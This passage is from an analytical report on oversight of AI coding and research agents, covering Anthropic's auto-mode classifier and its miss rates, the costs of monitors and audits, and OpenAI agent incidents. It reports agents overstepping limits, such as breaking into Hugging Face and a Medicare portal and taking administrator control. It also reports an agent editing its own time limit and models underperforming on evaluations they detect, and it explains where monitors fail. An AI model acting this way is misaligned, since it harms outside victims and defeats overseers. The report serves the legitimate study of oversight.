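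The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results that its tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so that a persuasive argument from the agent could not sway the decision. It left out the results because web pages and files may contain instructions planted to hijack the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. A separate probe scans for those instructions. The drawback is that if an agent tries to delete a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

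A blocked agent receives the reason for the block and usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running with no user to ask, the run ends.

More than 20 default rules cover actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security, skipping a required review and interfering with other people's jobs. Several of them protect outsiders as well as the user. In one case Anthropic describes among its own staff, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked it. In another case, auto mode stopped Claude from shutting down processes across roughly 2,000 units of running software and from making deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

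For many actions, though, the classifier's decision depends on whether the user authorised them. This protects the user from an agent that does too much, but it protects strangers less, because the user can't give permission on their behalf. Anthropic has made an exception for leaking data, which the classifier should refuse even if the user asks for it.

### How much the monitor misses

In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Each case was included because an employee had refused the action or because it was flagged afterwards, so the tests don't measure how the classifier handles overreach that nobody notices. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something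 the user said earlier as permission.

The first pass alone would have missed 6.6% of these cases, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of cases missed to 17%. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for fewer interruptions. Most customers would probably make the same choice. People who might be harmed by a missed action could well prefer the stricter setting, but they have no say.

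Anthropic judged 17% a large improvement for users who had been running the agent with no checks, and arguably a step back for those who read every command carefully. An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 suggests that few people may read that carefully. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what.

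Testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is a large-scale version of the planted-error test from the discussion of break-even rates.

Based on the published counts, human approval would have added little to the classifier. People blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, raising the share from 89.0% to 89.6%. The other 110 got past both. People caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked, so a person who approves commands one at a time is a poor backup for the classifier.

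Real sessions show a similar pattern. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that allow it to use their data. A model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

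Unlike the testers, these users were doing their own work. But they also chose their own mode, and those who approved commands by hand may have had riskier tasks. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates of harm in ordinary use, and they omit harm in both groups that the safety systems failed to flag.

### Is little lost when people stop approving?

The evidence supports a narrow version of this claim, that people who click through permission prompts add little to a monitor that checks the same commands. It does not show that little is lost when people stop checking agents altogether.

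The testers had nothing at stake. Real users might catch more than 13.6%, because an engineer asked to approve the deletion of her own database knows what is in it and will be held responsible for the loss. The high approval rates in normal use don't show whether real users would catch more.

Anthropic also ran and published the comparison, and it sells the product that came out ahead. The company did disclose unfavourable results, including the 17%, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for small design flaws to explain. Still, the results depend heavily on which dangerous commands the study planted. A classifier with rules against destruction is well suited to catching plainly destructive commands, but a person who knows the project might do better on a command that is dangerous only in that project.

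The most important limit is that approving single commands differs from reviewing finished work, which the experiment didn't test. A reviewer of finished code sees the whole change at once and can ask whether it does the right thing. Anthropic presents Adobe and Nuro, which runs research agents overnight, as successful users of auto mode. At both firms, auto mode replaced step-by-step approval, but engineers still receive the agents' finished changes for review.

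Auto mode also relies on that later check. It allows edits inside a project partly because people can review them afterwards. If a firm then drops the later review, as Vercel did for many of its low-risk changes, it loses a check whose value none of these figures measure. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### When the agent stops to ask

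An agent can also limit itself by stopping to ask the user a question. Unlike interruption, this works even if the user is not watching. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

Most of these stops were about completing the task. Claude offered a choice between approaches in 35% of them and requested diagnostic information or test results in 21%. It asked for approval before acting in 11%. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions and may not stop at the right moments.

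The layer fails when the agent reaches a limit and doesn't ask about it. Passi and Singh recall an early example from Sakana AI, whose "AI Scientist" automates research. When its experiments exceeded the researchers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Because the layer depends on the agent's own judgement, it gives the least protection when that judgement is faulty.

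### What the developer can see

A developer is well placed to notice rare faults that many customers share, but how much it sees depends on how the customer uses its model. Anthropic can follow a session in Claude Code, its own product, from start to finish. Other customers build their own agents, which send separate requests to the model through an API. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to join those requests into sessions.

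It therefore studied tool calls one at a time. If a clinic's agent finds a patient's record, drafts a letter and sends it to the wrong person, each request may look ordinary, and the mistake only appears when someone reviews them together.

The developer also knows little about the context of a request. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place, and it believes that many apparent data thefts were security tests. A customer might also review the agent's output later without leaving any sign in the traffic. Oversight can be overcounted too, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore thinks it probably overestimated the share of tool calls that came from agents with some kind of safeguard (80%) and the share that had a person involved in some way (73%).

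Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, though in a sample of nearly a million calls that is still about 8,000.

Privacy protections further limit what usage research can show. Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying data, and their method left out any type of task that only a few customers were carrying out. Customers have good reason to want both protections, but a new and dangerous use of agents would probably start with a few customers, so a study like this would miss it at first. The safety systems that flag individual sessions are separate from usage research, and an inventory should list them that way.

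### The customer's own logs and tests

The customer can see things that the developer can't, including the finished code, the databases and what happened after the agent finished. Records have also improved. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that since 11 August firms have been able to retrieve full transcripts of Claude Code sessions from their developers' machines. It adds that the logs don't show whether anyone had properly authorized the agent's access. Logs are also useful only if someone reads them, and a firm that has stopped reviewing has fewer people to do that.

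Tests need less attention once they are set up. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a customer can test an agent and a review policy together before relying on them. The customer defines a successful result and sets a reliability target. The framework runs the agent on sample cases and looks for the cheapest rule for sending some of the agent's results to a person. It then tests that rule, unchanged, on cases that weren't used to choose it.

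The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, tried the framework on 750 audits of patient records with 16 agent systems. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But reaching 76% would have required a person to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's results and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Two agents with the same error rate can need very different amounts of review because the rule may be better at picking out one agent's wrong answers than the other's.

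A customer about to cut back on review could use such a test to estimate what the reduced review would miss. The estimate covers only the agent and the kind of cases tested, so a new model needs a new test. It also counts only the failures the customer chose to define, which can include harm to outsiders but don't have to.

Tracing one harm through the inventory shows why it is useful. Suppose a firm asks a coding agent to speed up a web page, and the agent's change sometimes shows one visitor's address to another. The automatic check doesn't examine the edit because it is inside the project. Nothing prompts the agent to ask a question, and the developer sees a routine programming request. The firm's tests pass unless one of them checks for this fault, and an outside evaluation of the model would not have covered this firm's website. A colleague who read the change might have noticed the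 fault, but if no one reads it, a visitor will probably be the first to find out.

If the same agent tried to delete another team's live database, auto mode would have a good chance of stopping it. The oversight that remains is much better at catching single, conspicuous actions than at catching harm that looks like ordinary work.

### How harm surfaced in two incidents

Two incidents from 2026 show how long it can take for alerts, victims and later searches to reveal harm. In both, the agents were running in OpenAI's own training and testing, without the safeguards of its public products, and no customer was involved.

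Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) shows that several warnings preceded the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking ability, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI shut down the service, made repairs, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

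The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for material to help with their test tasks. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI, a customer, got in touch the next day to find out whether its own data were affected. OpenAI did not learn that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident until 20 July, when it was investigating a further alert and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

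OpenAI's security tools had therefore raised alerts twice before the break-in, but the response failed. The people in charge of it did not know how significant the agents' messages to one another were. An inventory that listed only "security monitoring: yes" would not have shown these problems.

It would also have mattered which safeguards were switched on. OpenAI was not using the automatic reviewer from its public products during the incident. When it later ran that reviewer on some of the records, it found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. According to Axios, the agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, so an inventory should note which safeguards an agent could reach.

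The Medicare case took far longer to surface. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents presented to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one public body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page says that the agent reportedly got around repeated access blocks but was not known to have accessed personal Medicare information.

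| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Did the victim notice by itself? | Yes, and announced it on 16 July | No sign that it did |
| OpenAI identified its agents' part | 20 July, after 9 days | By 12 August, after at most 54 days |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July, after 9 days | 10 September, after 83 days |

OpenAI emailed the agency's address for public tip-offs, and staff found the message a day and a half later. The agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

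According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face had noticed the attack, which led indirectly to the discovery of breaches that the Australian victim had apparently not noticed.

That kind of search is possible only if somebody has kept the records. OpenAI has been searching about 50 petabytes of records with some 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It has notified over 100 organisations of incidents. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and told the Australian inquiry that it had found no similar access to the country's government systems. Both companies were searching for activity by their own models. If an agent built by a customer did the same kind of damage, the model's developer might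 have records only of separate requests, and the customer might have kept no logs.

Faster detection is possible. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's evidence that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and raises an alarm if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. He said that with this monitoring in place, the company alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, though it is only one case, described by the company responsible. Part of the improvement came from OpenAI's new policy of telling victims before it fully understands what happened.

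### What outside evaluators get to examine

Outside evaluation can correct for a developer's interest in its own results, but only within the limits the developer sets. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to examine the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. Their analysis is 91 pages long, but that period excludes the messages in May, the alert in June and the days in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents.

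Apollo Research, a British AI safety start-up, also tested auto mode at Anthropic's request by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier, whose miss rate across all of them then fell from 12% to 7%. On another set that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. These attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic would expect from Claude unprompted, so the 7% doesn't predict the miss rate in normal use.

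Trajectory Labs tested 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which planted instructions might hijack an agent. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. Most of this protection came from the models, so the test provides limited evidence about the monitor. Even without the monitor, when permission checks were switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%.

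Such a result also goes out of date quickly. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that were public on 17 July 2026. By the time Anthropic published the findings three weeks later, OpenAI had released a new version of Codex's automatic reviewer. A customer who counts an outside evaluation as a layer of oversight should list the tested version and date beside it, and check both after each update to the agent.

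## Costing the missing oversight

An inventory may show that nobody is checking for a certain kind of failure. Whether somebody should depends on what the check costs and how much harm it would prevent for everyone affected. Customers leave out most of that harm when they calculate their break-even error rate, so they may drop a check whose value to society is well above its cost.

### A check worth $6 to society and 30 cents to the customer

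Suppose an agent fails badly in one task out of 100,000, and each failure costs $1 million. The average loss is then $10 per task. A reviewer who catches 60% of these failures prevents an average loss of $6 per check. If each check costs $5, society gains an average of $1 per check.

Now suppose the customer bears only 5% of the loss, perhaps because most victims never find out what harmed them. The check still costs the customer $5 but saves it only 30 cents. A firm that gives its agent 400 tasks a week would spend $104,000 a year checking them all and save itself about $6,200. The checks would save other people about $119,000. The firm would have to bear at least 83% of the loss before the checks paid for themselves.

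Catalini and colleagues add that checking is partly a public good, because one firm pays the whole cost of its checking while other firms can use the tools, precedents and safety knowledge it produces.

The numbers in the example are invented, and there are no good measurements to replace them. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible values to use in his economic model. Their central estimates implied that agents divert fairly little computing power to unauthorised tasks and that the shared risk adds little to the problem for now, but their adverse scenarios implied much greater losses. Estimates from language models are weak evidence, so anyone costing oversight should try several failure rates and several values for the customer's share.

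### How many tasks an audit must sample

An auditor doesn't need to check every task to learn whether an agent is dangerous. A random sample can show how high the failure rate could plausibly be. Suppose the auditor checks n independent tasks, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the result of another, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

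(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Engineers use the same reasoning to certify mechanical and electrical devices, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) explains.

To bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000, an auditor who recognises every failure needs 30,000 checks that find no failure. An auditor who notices only 60% of failures needs 30,000 / 0.6, or 50,000. At $5 per check, those 50,000 checks cost $250,000.

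| Upper bound on the failure rate | Perfect checks | Checks at a 0.6 detection rate | Cost at $5 a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 500 | $2,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | $25,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | $250,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 | $2.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 5 million | $25 million |

Even the $250,000 audit can't rule out large losses. If each failure costs $1 million, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means an average loss of $100 per task, ten times the loss in the example. Ruling out an average loss higher than the example's would take the $2.5 million audit.

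The bill also depends heavily on the auditor's detection rate, which has to be measured, for instance by planting known failures. An auditor who did no better than the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, who caught 13.6% of planted commands, would need about 221,000 checks, costing $1.1 million. An auditor who matched the automatic check's rate of 89% would need about 34,000.

If an audit finds a failure, establishing the same bound on the failure rate takes a larger sample and costs more. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates the sample sizes for a looser standard, a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. That standard requires 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two. In the $250,000 audit, one failure would raise the sample from 50,000 to about 79,000 and the cost to $395,000.

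A developer that learns of a failure will try to fix it, so the auditor then wants to know how likely the next session is to fail in a way nobody has seen. A formula that I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates this by dividing the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 50,000 sessions contain five such kinds, the estimate is 5 in 50,000, or 1 in 10,000.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, turn this idea into an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid even if the auditor checks the results after every session and stops as soon as they are good enough. Bounds designed for a fixed sample lose their guarantee when auditors do that. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the new bound was also tighter than the ones they derived from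 Good's formula. It does not measure how much damage a new kind of failure would do.

A published result of zero failures needs similar care. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns that repeated attempts at one task are no substitute for independent trials, and that nobody can interpret a reported 0% without knowing how many cases it covers. Trajectory Labs' tests of auto mode recorded zero successes in 720 attacks, which were 72 scenarios tried ten times each. If all 720 attempts were independent, the result would bound the success rate at about 0.4%. If all ten attempts at a scenario tend to end the same way, there are only 72 independent results, and the bound is about 4%.

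### Splitting the bill

If 1,000 customers use the same agent, they could split the $250,000 audit and pay $250 each. They could also supply the 50,000-task sample within a week. A single firm with 400 tasks a week would need 125 weeks, and the developer would probably replace the model long before then. With 1,000 such firms, each would have to contribute only 50 tasks.

Samples of this size are feasible. OpenAI reports a simulation on more than 54,000 of its internal coding-agent tasks in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. However, it reports the number of flags each model received, and a flag is not the same as a careful human check.

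The split works only if the customers use the same version of the model, with similar tools and permissions, for similar work. Suppose a tenth of them use the agent to make payments, and the dangerous failure occurs only in payments. The sample would contain about 5,000 payment tasks, enough to bound the failure rate among payments at 1 in 1,000. The customers making payments, who most need reassurance, would therefore get a bound ten times weaker than the bound for the whole sample.

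Even very large records can contain few examples of the cases that matter. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) studied 251,734 purchases at a multinational company. When they sorted the decisions by circumstances such as purchase value, about 12.5% involved a combination of situation and action that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the records.

The sample must also represent what the agent does. Customers will want to leave out confidential or embarrassing tasks, and those may be the risky ones. Li and colleagues extend their method to samples that differ from real use, but the auditor has to know how they differ. If the party under audit tampers with the evidence, a larger sample may not help much. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated developers who answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different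 input. Access to the model's internal workings was decisive in detecting this, but more queries and computing power mattered more in an audit for unequal treatment of two groups. Both experiments audited small classifiers, so the results may not apply to agents.

Even when all these conditions hold, each customer would rather let the others pay. Suppose the audit's result is worth $400 to each of them. If all 1,000 pay $250, each gains $150. A customer who refuses raises everyone else's share by about 25 cents and gains the full $400. A customer who pays $250 when nobody else does gets only 50 checks, which would bound the failure rate at 10%.

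Customers could sign a pledge that takes effect only when enough of them have joined. That removes the risk of paying for a useless audit, but staying out is still cheaper for anyone who expects the pledge to succeed. The organisers could withhold the results from those who didn't pay, but if the audit leads the developer to fix a fault, everyone gets the fix. The customers' $400 also leaves out the strangers who bear most of the loss in the example and would benefit most from the audit. Few of them know they are at risk, so they are unlikely to organise and pay for it.

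### Where random sampling fails

Very rare failures are the most obvious difficulty, because the number of tests needed grows tenfold each time the target rate falls tenfold. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model has a certain harm rate or half that rate. Kaur calculates that if the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 tests without a failure can't halve the odds that the model has the higher rate.

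Auditors can do better than random sampling by deliberately trying to elicit harm. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a test elicits harm 90% of the time from an unsafe model and 10% of the time from a safe one. A single attempt that elicits no harm is then as informative as about 4,400 random prompts that produce no harm, at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Such a test helps determine whether a model is dangerous, but it doesn't measure how often the danger will arise in ordinary work. Someone also has to suspect the danger before they can design the test.

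Random sampling also misleads if an agent recognises tests and behaves better in them, because 50,000 clean results then show only how it behaves in tests. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, and OpenAI names evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests for Astra. An auditor can avoid much of this problem by sampling records of finished work for real customers, but any harm found in those records has already happened.

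Samples go out of date when the model is updated. The Anthropic agent asked another agent to push a fix after its model was upgraded, and records from before the upgrade might not have shown that it would do this. If a developer changed the model every two months and each version needed a fresh audit, the annual bill would rise to $1.5 million, or $1,500 for each of the 1,000 customers. Some old evidence may still apply after a small update, but there is no formula for how much.

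An audit can miss slow harm entirely, however large the sample, if the auditor can't yet recognise the failures in it. Catalini and colleagues argue that checking becomes more expensive the longer the consequences take to appear, and that an agent can do well on short-term measures while the failure stays hidden for years.

### What monitors cost to run

Monitors can check every task for far less than a person would charge. Developers usually state the cost as a share of the computing power the model uses. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its first classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content such as help with chemical weapons, added 23.7% to computing costs. Their successors add roughly 1%, measured on traffic from an older model, Claude Opus 4.0.

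The saving comes from doing the work in stages. A probe reads the internal activity that the model produces anyway and screens every exchange. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a more expensive classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the formula for a system with two stages:

total cost = cost of the first stage + f × cost of the second stage

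Here f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues use illustrative figures in which a probe needs about 0.1% of the main model's computing and a large separate classifier needs about 25%. If 4% of traffic reached the classifier, the two stages would together need 1.1%. One weakness is that the second stage does not check what the probe lets through, and they had not tested the system against people trying to fool it.

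The 1% figure is credible. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper behind it, reports a 40-fold reduction in computing compared with an intermediate design, which used about one and a half times as much as the first classifiers. That works out at 0.9%. But the figure is for screening conversations for forbidden content, and it would be a mistake to use it to budget for agent oversight.

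Monitoring what agents do costs more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the compute being monitored, with wide variation between workloads. Detectors that need little compute run constantly, and automated investigators then examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI built this for training and testing, and has since added similar monitoring to all tool use by Astra's outside customers, "with significant compute cost".

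People still have to deal with what a monitor finds. In Pal and Bhattacharya's cost formula, the total depends on how many decisions go to a person and how much more a person costs than a machine. At Gusto, a payroll software company, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of Claude Code sessions. The agent can usually find another way to proceed, so most blocks may need no human attention. But if looking into each of those sessions took $5 of a person's time, the average cost across all sessions would be 50 cents per session, which is more than the 30 cents a check saves the customer in the example.

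For 1,000 firms with 400 tasks a week each, and assuming $1 of computing per task, the yearly costs would be:

| Arrangement | All 1,000 firms | Each firm |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks every task | $104 million | $104,000 |
| A monitor at 20% of computing | $4.2 million | $4,160 |
| A monitor at 1% of computing | $208,000 | $208 |
| People look into alerts on 10% of tasks | $10.4 million | $10,400 |
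| A 50,000-task audit every two months | $1.5 million | $1,500 |

The more expensive monitor, the audits and the people who answer the monitor's alerts would together cost about $16 million a year. If they caught 60% of failures, they would prevent losses of about $125 million. But each firm's own saving would be only about $6,200, which covers the monitor but not the people who answer its alerts, so a customer deciding alone might well buy the software and ignore the alerts.

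The 60% is the least certain number in this calculation, because monitors are worse at catching harm that looks like ordinary work. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checking another with the same weaknesses will tend to miss the same failures, even though more work appears to be verified. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The audits are therefore worth paying for even with a monitor in place, because they can sample the tasks it passed and estimate how much it misses.

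### Four tests for any payer

In the example, a year of checks prevents about $125,000 of harm per firm, but the firm has reason to spend only about $6,200 on them because most of the harm falls on others. Any other payer will also have reason to underspend if it bears little of the harm. A payer that can pass the cost on to all customers, through a price, a premium or a tax, can at least overcome free riding among them.

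Whoever pays for oversight may not be able to see all the evidence, because a customer sees only its own tasks and an outsider sees only what the developer agrees to show. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation into the Hugging Face attack, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. More money would not have changed those terms. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors who can't get full access to a model could bargain for more data or computing power instead. That helps in some kinds of audit but is a poor substitute when the evidence may be false.

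The payer must also be able to act on a finding, or have a firm agreement with someone who can. A customer can stop using an agent but can't repair the model, and an auditor may only be able to publish its findings. In June, OpenAI staff left the agents' hacking test running after an alert. The company now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

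Finally, the payer may stop paying after years without an incident. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a firm with 400 tasks a week has about a 35% chance of going five years without a failure, and its managers could easily conclude that the checks were a waste. Across all 1,000 firms, the same rate produces about 208 failures a year, so a payer that sees every firm's cases is much less likely to mistake luck for safety. If failures are rarer still, even that payer will have years without one. A long record with no known failures is evidence that the agent is safe, but only if someone would have noticed the failures and the agent in use is the same one that produced the record.

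## When the developer pays

A developer can build a monitor once and run it for all its customers, so the developer is the obvious candidate to pay for oversight that no single customer would buy. In the example of 1,000 firms, oversight costing about $16 million a year prevented about $125 million of harm. That spending makes sense for any payer that bears at least 13% of the harm, but the customers bore only 5%. A developer might bear more, and oversight can also help it sell its product.

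### What a developer gains from oversight

After a scandal, a developer can lose even customers whose own agents never did anything wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a serious incident would cost the developer in the example $50 million in lost profit. If oversight cuts the yearly chance of such an incident from 30% to 10%, it saves the developer an average of $10 million a year. If the developer also has to pay for 5% of the harm, oversight saves it another $6.2 million, and the total just covers the $16 million.

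Both savings depend on people tracing the harm to the developer. If a coding agent's change shows one visitor's address to another, the visitor will complain to the firm that owns the website, and few people will ask which model wrote the code. A break-in at a well-known company makes headlines that name the developer. Developers therefore have the most reason to pay for checks against conspicuous failures, which are also the ones auto mode is best at stopping.

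The threat of liability has become more concrete. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But OpenAI itself was running the agents in that attack, so a win for the state might settle little about who is liable when a customer runs the agent.

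Oversight can also increase sales. Anthropic reports that at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, the people using it complete about 25% more code changes, and that the feature makes its newer models more practical to leave running for hours. Those people may have been more productive to begin with. Even so, a customer who no longer has to approve each step can give the agent more work, so the developer sells more of its product.

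Customers had also been weakening the older checks. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules permitted almost any command. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules while it is on, so Anthropic was partly paying to restore a check that its users had removed.

A developer can use the results of one test to improve the product for every customer. After Apollo Research found attacks that got past the classifier, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the user's environment. It now checks, for example, whether code is going to a public or private destination and whether a command would discard unsaved work. A single customer could not have paid for that improvement and delivered it to all the others.

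This ability to act on a finding is the developer's greatest strength as a payer. It can retrain the model, tighten a rule or change a default, and the change reaches every customer of its own service. But its access to evidence is much less complete, especially for agents that customers have built themselves, and a bigger budget would not by itself let it into a customer's databases.

### What developers pay for now

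Auto mode's classifier uses extra tokens, the small units of text that developers bill for. On 7 August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging for these extra tokens on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. It said it planned to do the same within about a month for Claude Enterprise, its API and the cloud platforms that resell its models, and to make auto mode the default there.

That plan seems to have been delayed. In a 22 October update, Anthropic told Enterprise administrators to expect an email before auto mode became their default, but did not mention the charge. Business customers, who probably give agents much of their riskiest work, may therefore still be paying for the check.

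Customers have one less reason to switch off a check that is free. But because Anthropic pays for it, the company saves money whenever it makes the check cheaper or runs it less often. Some of these savings, such as those from screening in two stages, are harmless. Others would lower the detection rate, and customers would have trouble noticing.

Anthropic also paid outsiders to test auto mode. It hired the research vendor that recruited the 1,053 testers, and it commissioned Trajectory Labs' study of planted instructions. Apollo Research worked with the company for two weeks, though Anthropic has not said whether it paid for the work.

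The Trajectory Labs study shows both the value of commissioned tests and a problem with them. Besides its clean result for Claude Code in auto mode, it found that 5.83% of attacks succeeded against a GPT-5.6 model in OpenAI's Codex with the automatic reviewer switched on. The result is more credible because Anthropic never saw the scenarios, and the attackers had tuned them against an older Claude model that is not in the results. Both products also used the same browser connection, which lacked the extra safeguards in each company's own. But Anthropic commissioned the comparison and published it in a product announcement, and readers can't know whether it would have published an unfavorable result.

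OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for independent tests of unreleased models to GPT-4. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, among other things. It started paying for oversight of deployed agents more recently than for outside tests, and that spending now includes monitoring all tool use by Astra's outside customers.

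It is hard to tell how much money this oversight involves. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. AI safety includes many things besides monitoring customers' agents, so that figure doesn't show how many alerts a person will read.

### Evaluators inside the companies

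In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised closer outside checks by embedded evaluators, who belong to another organisation but work inside the developer, with access to its systems and staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to host them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised them "employee-like access". Apollo Research welcomed the idea in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

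The two sides then argued about publication. Unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*) that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text of reports.

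Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit that had examined the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Other evaluators start with narrower access and fewer rights to publish.

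OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developer. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI's researchers find and correct faults during training.

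The terms differ a great deal between evaluators:

| Evaluator and host | What it can examine | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
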